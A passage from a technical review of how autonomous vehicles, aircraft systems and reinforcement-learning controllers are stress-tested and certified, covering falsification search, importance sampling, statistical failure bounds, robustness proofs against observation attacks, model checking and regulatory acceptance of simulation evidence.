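Khandait and colleagues prove that the tilted distribution is the closest to the original among all distributions with at least the same average score. They also prove that tilting makes failures more common if failing runs tend to score higher than safe ones. Tilting inputs and runs jointly works better than choosing the input alone, because a failure may need a rare input and then a rare run. They show that this advantage disappears when the simulator is deterministic, since the input then determines the run.

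They compared DiffTilt with FReaK, a falsification tool that fits a simplified model of the system's dynamics. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded and the average number of simulations per successful attempt. DiffTilt's model had already been trained on 4,000 runs, and the search started from a batch of 16. In the parking tasks, "failure" means that a tractor and trailer reach the goal.

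| Task | FReaK | DiffTilt |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 10, average 4.8 | 0 |
| Five cars: every gap stays above 7.5 | 10, average 110.5 | 10, average 18.1 |
| Five cars: last gap keeps returning to at least 8 for 5 s | 10, average 176.7 | 3, average 25.3 |
| Trailer, no obstacles, tight tolerance | 1, average 133 | 10, average 30.9 |
| Trailer, narrow parking space | 10, average 50.8 | 10, average 46.6 |

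DiffTilt is clearly better on the open trailer task, where it could follow a detailed cost for reaching the goal while FReaK had to work from a logical formula. On the car requirements, DiffTilt's low simulation counts leave out its 4,000 training runs. FReaK's averages for all six five-car requirements add up to about 350 simulations, so DiffTilt would need fewer simulations in total only over a much longer list of requirements. With 500 training runs, DiffTilt's success rates fell on most tasks.

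None of these numbers is a failure probability. Although DiffTilt's theory comes from estimation, it is so far a falsification method. The tilted distribution would be a valid proposal for importance sampling if the tester knew its density and weighted each run accordingly, but the experiments stop at the first violation and use no weights. The diffusion model also learns from randomly sampled inputs, which may not resemble normal operation.

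### Accelerated driving tests

The weights become more uneven as runs get longer, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios $p/q$ at every step. In a road test with thousands of steps, even a proposal that changes the traffic only slightly at each step leaves a few runs with nearly all the weight.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by changing the traffic only at dangerous moments. At all other steps, the surrounding vehicles behave as in recorded traffic, so the ratio is 1. If a driver beside the tested car would cut in at a dangerous moment with a probability of 0.001, and the test raises this to 0.1, a crash after the cut-in counts as 0.01 of a crash.

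A neural network learns when to intervene and how strongly. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because almost every step of a drive is uneventful and provides no information about what causes a crash. Dense reinforcement learning removes those steps from the training data and connects the critical ones. Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, gives the example of keeping the moment when another driver runs a red light and dropping the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected.

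Feng and colleagues report that this speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 without biasing the crash rate. They also tested a real car running the Autoware driving software on motorway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic. As with any learned proposal, the estimate is unbiased on average over repeated tests, but if the network never learned to provoke some kind of crash, most individual estimates would leave that crash out.

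Later work has moved towards generating whole failure sequences for a given traffic situation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a diffusion model on a four-way junction with one other vehicle. Given any starting positions and speeds, the model generates sequences of observation errors that make the tested car crash.

All these estimates depend on the disturbance model, and they are more sensitive to it when failures are rarer. In the four-disturbance example, increasing the true standard deviation from 1 to 1.1 raises the failure probability by about half, from 0.023 to 0.035. If the system failed only when the disturbances summed to at least 10, the same 10 per cent error would raise the probability almost tenfold, from one in 3.5 million to one in 360,000.

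Importance sampling does make such errors easier to examine because, as Lipkis and Agogino note, a tester can reuse the sampled runs to analyse a changed model of the environment. If new traffic records show that drivers cut in twice as often as previously estimated, each crash after a single cut-in counts for 0.02 instead of 0.01, and the tester can recompute the crash rate without running the simulator again.

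## What a search can certify

A failure found by a search can be checked in one run. The tree search of Lee and colleagues returns the list of random seeds that produced each failure, so anyone with the same simulator and the same version of the policy can replay it. One successful replay disproves the claim that the policy never fails in that simulator, even if the search found the failure by luck. If a search finds no failures, the policy may have none, or the search may have looked in the wrong places, and its records can be identical in both cases.

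Even a replayable failure refutes only the claim that the system never fails. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, give the example of an aircraft's terrain warning that comes too late for a certain combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain. The fault is real, but a certification authority still has to know how often the fleet meets that combination. Three failures in 1,000 random flights would not settle whether the failure rate exceeds a limit of one in 1,000, because a system exactly at that limit would fail three or more times in 1,000 flights about 8 per cent of the time.

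Formal verification can prove that a mathematical model has no failures. Lee and colleagues note that it scales poorly, so engineers often apply it to a simplified model or to part of a system. It can also be inconclusive, because a property may hold even when a theorem prover finds no proof.

### Convergence in the limit

The theorem that tree search eventually converges on the best run does not give the number of iterations needed. Suppose a policy fails only if a gust that occurs once in a million draws arrives at the first step. With Lee and colleagues' limit on new seeds, the search tries about 320 first-step seeds in 2,000 iterations, which gives it about a 0.03 per cent chance of drawing the gust. Random sampling draws a new first gust in every run, so 2,000 runs give it a 0.2 per cent chance. The tree search would need about 26 million iterations to try a million first-step seeds.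 Limiting new seeds helps when a failure builds up over several steps, but here it makes the search less likely than random sampling to find the failure.

The search also gives no signal that it is complete. It keeps returning near misses both when the policy cannot fail and when a failure exists that the search has not yet found.

A finite search amounts to a proof if it covers every case. With three possible wind strengths at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 sequences, and a simulator that takes one second per run can test them all in about 16 hours. If the policy and the simulator have no other randomness, finding no failures proves that the policy never fails with those three wind strengths, but it doesn't rule out failures at the strengths in between.

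### Counting independent runs

Plain random sampling does come with a guarantee at a finite budget. If a policy's failure probability is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the failure probability were above $3/n$, $n$ runs would all pass less than 5 per cent of the time. A tester who sees no failures in $n$ runs can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below $3/n$. This confidence level is not the probability that the policy is safe, which also depends on how plausible its safety was before testing. One failure in the $n$ runs raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$.

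Ray and Thakkar calculate that certifying a failure probability of one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure. At one second per run, that is 95 years on one processor or five weeks on 1,000. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the same calculation, the company would need about 300 million miles without such an accident to show that its cars were worth deploying.

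A limit on average cost can be much easier to certify. Suppose a walking robot can incur a cost of at most 1,000 per run, and the limit on its average cost is 25. If $n$ random runs all have zero cost, the chance of a run with any cost is below $3/n$, so the average cost is below $3{,}000/n$, and 120 such runs are enough. If the runs instead have an average cost of 19, the tester needs about 42,000 of them to show that the true average is below 25 using Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the runs are independent and that their costs lie between 0 and 1,000. A method that uses the measured spread of the costs may need far fewer.

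### Why adaptive runs do not count

The $3/n$ bound requires independent runs that each have the same chance $p$ of failing. A search breaks both conditions by design. If 1,500 of a tree search's 2,000 runs begin with the same gust, those 1,500 runs share a single draw of it. Importance sampling can correct for a changed distribution, but it needs a weight for each run, which a tree search or a trained adversary usually does not provide.

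For the kinds of failure that a directed search is good at finding, a clean result from the search may well be stronger evidence than the same number of clean random runs. To quantify the difference, the tester would have to know how often the search finds a failure when one exists. The tester can estimate this rate by planting known faults in a policy and counting how many the search detects, but the estimate applies only to faults that resemble the planted ones.

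Random runs can also lose their guarantee if the tester decides when to stop by looking at the results. Suppose a policy's failure probability is 0.003, and a tester restarts the count after each failure until 1,000 runs in a row succeed. A single block of 1,000 runs would have no failures only 5 per cent of the time, but this tester will eventually get such a block, after about 6,400 runs on average. Ray and Thakkar avoid the problem with a confidence sequence, a series of somewhat wider intervals that hold simultaneously at every number of runs. The tester can then stop at any time, as long as every run is counted.

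A clean record also applies only to the policy that was tested. Retraining changes network weights that many decisions share, so a policy that has learned to survive a crosswind may start to fail in calm air. Ray and Thakkar similarly note that when ordinary software is repaired, its failure rate may need to be certified again. Retesting requires fresh runs, because if the tester's old runs were used as training data, repeating them mainly shows whether the policy has learned those cases.

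Choosing among policies weakens the bound even without retraining. If a developer tests 50 policies for 1,000 runs each, and every one has a failure probability of 0.003, two or three of them will show no failures by luck. To be 95 per cent confident about whichever policy the developer picks, the bound has to be $6.9/n$ instead of $3/n$.

### An upper bound on every observation attack

Against an attacker, sampling from normal operation is no help, and a certificate has to cover every attack within the perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues prove such a bound. If a policy $\pi$ meets its cost threshold $d$ without an attack, then under any attack $\nu$ its expected discounted cost satisfies

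$$J_C(\pi \circ \nu) \le d + \frac{2 C_m L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\right)\left(p_{\max} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, $C_m$ is the highest possible cost of one step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. From any state, the chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step is at most $p_{\max}$. The policy has smoothness constant $L$, so a change of size $\epsilon$ in the observation can move at most $L\epsilon$ of the probability from some actions to others.

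Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$, $C_m = 1$ and $p_{\max} = 1$. At each step, the attack can then move at most 5 per cent of the probability. The bound builds up as follows:

- One false reading adds at most $2 \times 0.05 \times (1 + 99) = 10$ to the expected cost.
- False readings throughout the run multiply this by $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, giving 1,000.
- The attack also leads the policy into states that it would rarely visit otherwise, and the correction for this adds 19,800.

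The bound is therefore the threshold plus 20,800. But the discounted total cannot exceed 100 at these settings, so the bound excludes nothing. With the other settings unchanged, it becomes informative only when $L\epsilon$ is below about 0.0025. Limiting the increase in cost to 5 would require $L\epsilon$ to be below 0.00023.

Real policies are unlikely to be that smooth. Liu and colleagues used perturbation budgets of 0.025 and 0.05, which would require an $L$ below 0.1 and 0.05, respectively. If a policy's average action changes by one unit for each unit of change in a single reading, and its actions have a random spread of 0.1 around that average, its $L$ is about 4. A deterministic policy has no finite $L$ unless it always takes the same action, because the probability distributions for two different actions don't overlap.

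Liu and colleagues cite the probability of entering an unsafe state as a reason for a policy to stay away from danger. At this discount factor, however, lowering $p_{\max}$ from 1 to 0 reduces the added cost only from 20,800 to 20,592. They also call the bound tight because it shrinks to the threshold when $L$ or $\epsilon$ goes to zero, but this shows only that the bound is exact for an attack that has no effect.

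A simpler argument gives a better bound. If an attack moves at most 5 per cent of the probability at each step, an attacked run and an ordinary run can be paired so that they stay identical for $t$ steps with a probability of at least $0.95^t$. Even if the attack adds the full cost of 1 at every step from the moment the runs differ, the expected total rises by at most 84. This bound never exceeds the physical maximum, but it is still weak, and limiting the increase to 5 would require $L\epsilon$ to be below about 0.0005. Most of the remaining weakness arises because both proofs assume so little about the system that one changed action may lead to a cost at every later step. A useful bound would need physical facts, such as how quickly the robot can accelerate and how soon it can slow down again.

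A computed attack can underestimate the worst case, because the cost it reaches is only a lower bound. Suppose the threshold is 5, the strongest computed attack reaches a cost of 3, and the best proven upper bound is 84. The policy has passed its test, but its worst case could be anywhere from 3 to 84.

### Proofs about neural policies

Certified robustness replaces the search for a harmful reading with a calculation that covers all readings within the budget. A simple version passes intervals through the network. For example, if a neuron computes $\max(0, 2a - b)$, where $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $b$ between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range that must contain the policy's action. The range is usually too wide, because the method treats neurons' outputs as if they could vary independently.

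Exact methods avoid this excess but take more computation. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of an experimental neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. The properties concerned single decisions, such as which advice a network gives for a range of aircraft positions and speeds. The proofs did not establish whether a sequence of such decisions keeps two aircraft apart.

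Reachability analysis extends the calculation to a whole run. It starts with a set of possible states. For each step, it computes every action the policy might take and a set that contains every possible next state. If none of these sets touches an unsafe state, no run that starts in the first set can fail. The method needs limits on the disturbances. It also needs the equations of motion, so it does not work on a black-box simulator.

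Errors can also accumulate from step to step. Suppose a vehicle is up to 1 metre from the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller removes a tenth of the distance. The true range shrinks to 0.9 metres after one step and to half a centimetre after 50. A crude interval calculation ignores that the correction depends on the position. It combines a position of 1 metre with the correction meant for −1 metre, so the range grows to 1.1 metres after one step and 117 metres after 50. Better tools track this dependence, but the computing time they need rises with the number of state variables and the size of the network.

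A third approach certifies the total over a run without tracking the states. Kumar, Levine and Feizi, in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), add normally distributed noise to each observation before it reaches the policy, which makes small false readings harder to distinguish from the noise. Suppose the noisy policy keeps its total cost within a limit with probability $q$ when nobody attacks it. Under any attack of total size $B$, it still does so with a probability of at least

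$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $B$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes in the run.

With $q = 0.99$ and noise of $\sigma = 0.2$, an attack of total size 0.2 leaves a guaranteed probability of 91 per cent. Changing a single reading by 0.05 at each of 200 steps gives a total size of 0.71, and the guarantee falls to 11 per cent. Raising the noise to $\sigma = 1$ would increase it to 95 per cent, but only if the policy still achieved $q = 0.99$ with noise 20 times as large as the change in each reading. The certificate covers only the noisy policy, and the tester has to estimate $q$ from independent runs.

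### Model checking joined to a search

Another way to make a proof manageable is to replace the policy and its environment with a small graph. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, combine such a proof with a search for what it misses:

1. Group the states in recorded runs into clusters, and estimate from the recordings how often the policy moves from one cluster to another.
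2. Mark a cluster as unsafe if a neural network trained to predict future cost, the risk critic, gives it a high value.
3. Use Storm, a program that computes exact probabilities on such graphs, to check whether the policy reaches its goal without entering an unsafe cluster often enough.
4. If Storm finds no violation, run the policy from the riskiest recorded states, and alter states that resemble the recordings to make them less familiar.

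The chance that both stages miss an existing violation is at most $\delta$, according to a theorem that rests on three strong assumptions. Every unsafe run must either appear in the graph or start in a cluster marked as high-risk. The risk critic must be accurate to within a fixed error in every state. An ensemble of neural networks must detect unfamiliar situations with an error probability of at most $\delta$. The first assumption already includes much of what a tester wants to establish. The proof also does not account for the search's limited budget, which was 100 episodes in the experiments.

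Le and colleagues tested the method on two navigation tasks and on insulin dosing for a simulated diabetes patient. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. They also ran the search to look for violations that Storm had missed. They then repeated both stages on the navigation tasks with a safety shield, which switches to a more cautious policy when the predicted risk is high.

| | Maze | Navigation2 |
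|---|---|---|
| Violations found by search, no shield | 94 | 86 |
| Violations found by Storm, with shield | 0 | 0 |
| Violations found by search, with shield | 63 | 57 |

With the shield on, a tester who relied on Storm alone would have passed both policies. The graph was already a rough copy of the original policy. The action assigned to a cluster matched the policy's own in 83 per cent of clusters in Navigation2, 51 per cent in Maze and 37 per cent in the insulin task. With a standard clustering method instead, Storm found two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other tasks. A proof about a graph is exact, but it applies to the policy only to the extent that the graph matches the policy.

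A tester would have to replay each violation the search reports from a normal starting state before treating it as a failure of the policy. The published algorithm records a violation when the risk critic's prediction passes a threshold, whether or not a collision follows. It also alters states directly, and the policy might never reach some of the altered states.

### Proving most cases and sampling the rest

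Ray and Thakkar combine proof and sampling in a way that does not depend on a learned risk estimate. Suppose a proof covers every input except for a region that has probability $w$ in normal use. If the failure probability inside this region is $p_R$, the overall failure probability is $w\,p_R$. To certify that this is below a limit $\tau$, the tester samples only from the unproven region and needs

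$$n = \frac{3w}{\tau}$$

runs without a failure. For a limit of one in a billion, an unproven region with a probability of one in 1,000 reduces the three billion runs to three million. With one in a million, 3,000 runs are enough. If $w$ is already below $\tau$, the tester needs no runs at all.

The DiSE tool divides a program's inputs into regions according to the branches the program takes. At each step, it either samples inside a region or tries to prove the region safe or unsafe, depending on which should narrow the final interval more for the same computing time. In one example, small inputs are much more common than large ones, and a fault can occur only for inputs of 50 or more. A single solver call proves that inputs below 50, which make up 99.4 per cent of cases, are safe. Each sample from the remaining region is then about 176 times as informative as one drawn from all inputs.

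DiSE works on deterministic programs that do integer arithmetic and have independent inputs whose distribution is known exactly. The researchers began with 601 benchmark programs and kept 126. Most of the others used unsupported features, had no random input, produced errors or took too long. DiSE determined the exact failure rate for 59 of the 126, and plain sampling for none. Sampling's intervals had a smaller median half-width (0.0005, against 0.0030 for DiSE), largely because many of the failure rates were close to zero.

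Nobody appears to have done this for a constrained policy, but reachability analysis could in principle supply the proof. Suppose it shows that a spaceship lands safely if none of 100 independent, normally distributed gusts exceeds 5 standard deviations. A larger gust occurs in about 0.006 per cent of landings. Certifying a failure probability of one in a billion would then take about 172,000 simulated landings that include such a gust. These simulations would take little computation, but the 0.006 per cent figure comes from the far tail of the disturbance model, where the model is hardest to check. If such gusts were ten times as common, the same simulations would certify a failure probability of only one in 100 million.

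### Certificates for uncertain parameters

*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose transition probabilities depend on parameters a tester may not know exactly, such as wind speed or how often a radio link drops a message. For each setting of the parameters, a model checker can calculate whether the system meets a requirement such as "the probability of an error is below 1 per cent". The question is which settings break a requirement and how many random settings a tester must try to find out.

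The method evaluates each requirement at 111 to 181 random settings, fits a simple curve to the results, and adds a safety margin to mark out the settings that might break the requirement. Because the curve could be wrong, the researchers check it against exact calculations at 256 new random settings. They do this for 28 requirements on ten models, mostly of communication protocols.

For 27 of the requirements, the marked region contained every violation found among the 256 new settings. If only one requirement were being tested, the $3/n$ rule would limit the probability of a violation outside the region to about 1.2 per cent. The researchers' limit was 3.1 per cent because they wanted 97.5 per cent confidence that all 84 of their bounds held at once. The remaining requirement had one violation outside the region and a limit of 4.1 per cent. These limits depend only on the 256 new settings.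 The researchers do not claim the theoretical guarantee that exists for curves fitted in a certain way, because they changed the fitting procedure to avoid unstable curves.

The certificates also show how many random settings are enough to test. With 9 to 13, depending on the model, the expected number of requirements with undiscovered violations is at most 0.1. These numbers are small because each requirement fails in at least about a quarter of the settings. For a single violation that occupies one millionth of the settings, meeting the same target would take about 2.3 million random settings.

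The experiments assume that every setting within a chosen range is equally likely. The method also needs a finite model of the system, and the largest model it could handle within 30 minutes in the experiments had about 3.3 million states. A robot with continuous positions and speeds would first have to be reduced to such a model, and the certificate would not cover errors in that reduction.

### What regulators accept from simulation

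Aviation guidance in the United States and Europe expects a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by operation alone would take three billion hours without a failure. Authorities therefore rely on other evidence for software. Under the standard DO-178C, developers have to show that they specified, reviewed and tested the software with a rigour that matches the harm it could cause. A supplement, DO-333, lets formal proofs replace some of the tests.

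Aircraft collision avoidance is a partial exception, because simulation contributes directly to the safety case. Engineers draw random encounters from a model of real air traffic and compare the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system. The runs are independent, so they can support a statistical claim, unlike the stress tests of ACAS X.

The rules for learned controllers are less settled. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered supervised and unsupervised learning but left reinforcement learning for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's AI roadmap, published the same year, distinguished systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. A test result can apply to a fixed system until someone retrains it.

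The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, give an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. Demonstrating this by the $3/n$ rule would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than eight years for 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day. The regulation accepts simulated tests as part of the evidence, but the manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible, partly by comparing their results with physical tests.

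Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, manufacturers may use simulation to check their safety concept, especially in situations that are hard to reproduce on a track. They must show that the simulator is valid for those situations, and simulation may not replace the physical tests that the regulation prescribes. The UN's forum for vehicle rules scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft relies on a safety case from the manufacturer, together with audits, tests and monitoring of vehicles in service. A stress test could contribute to the safety case by showing which hazards the manufacturer looked for and how it dealt with those it found.
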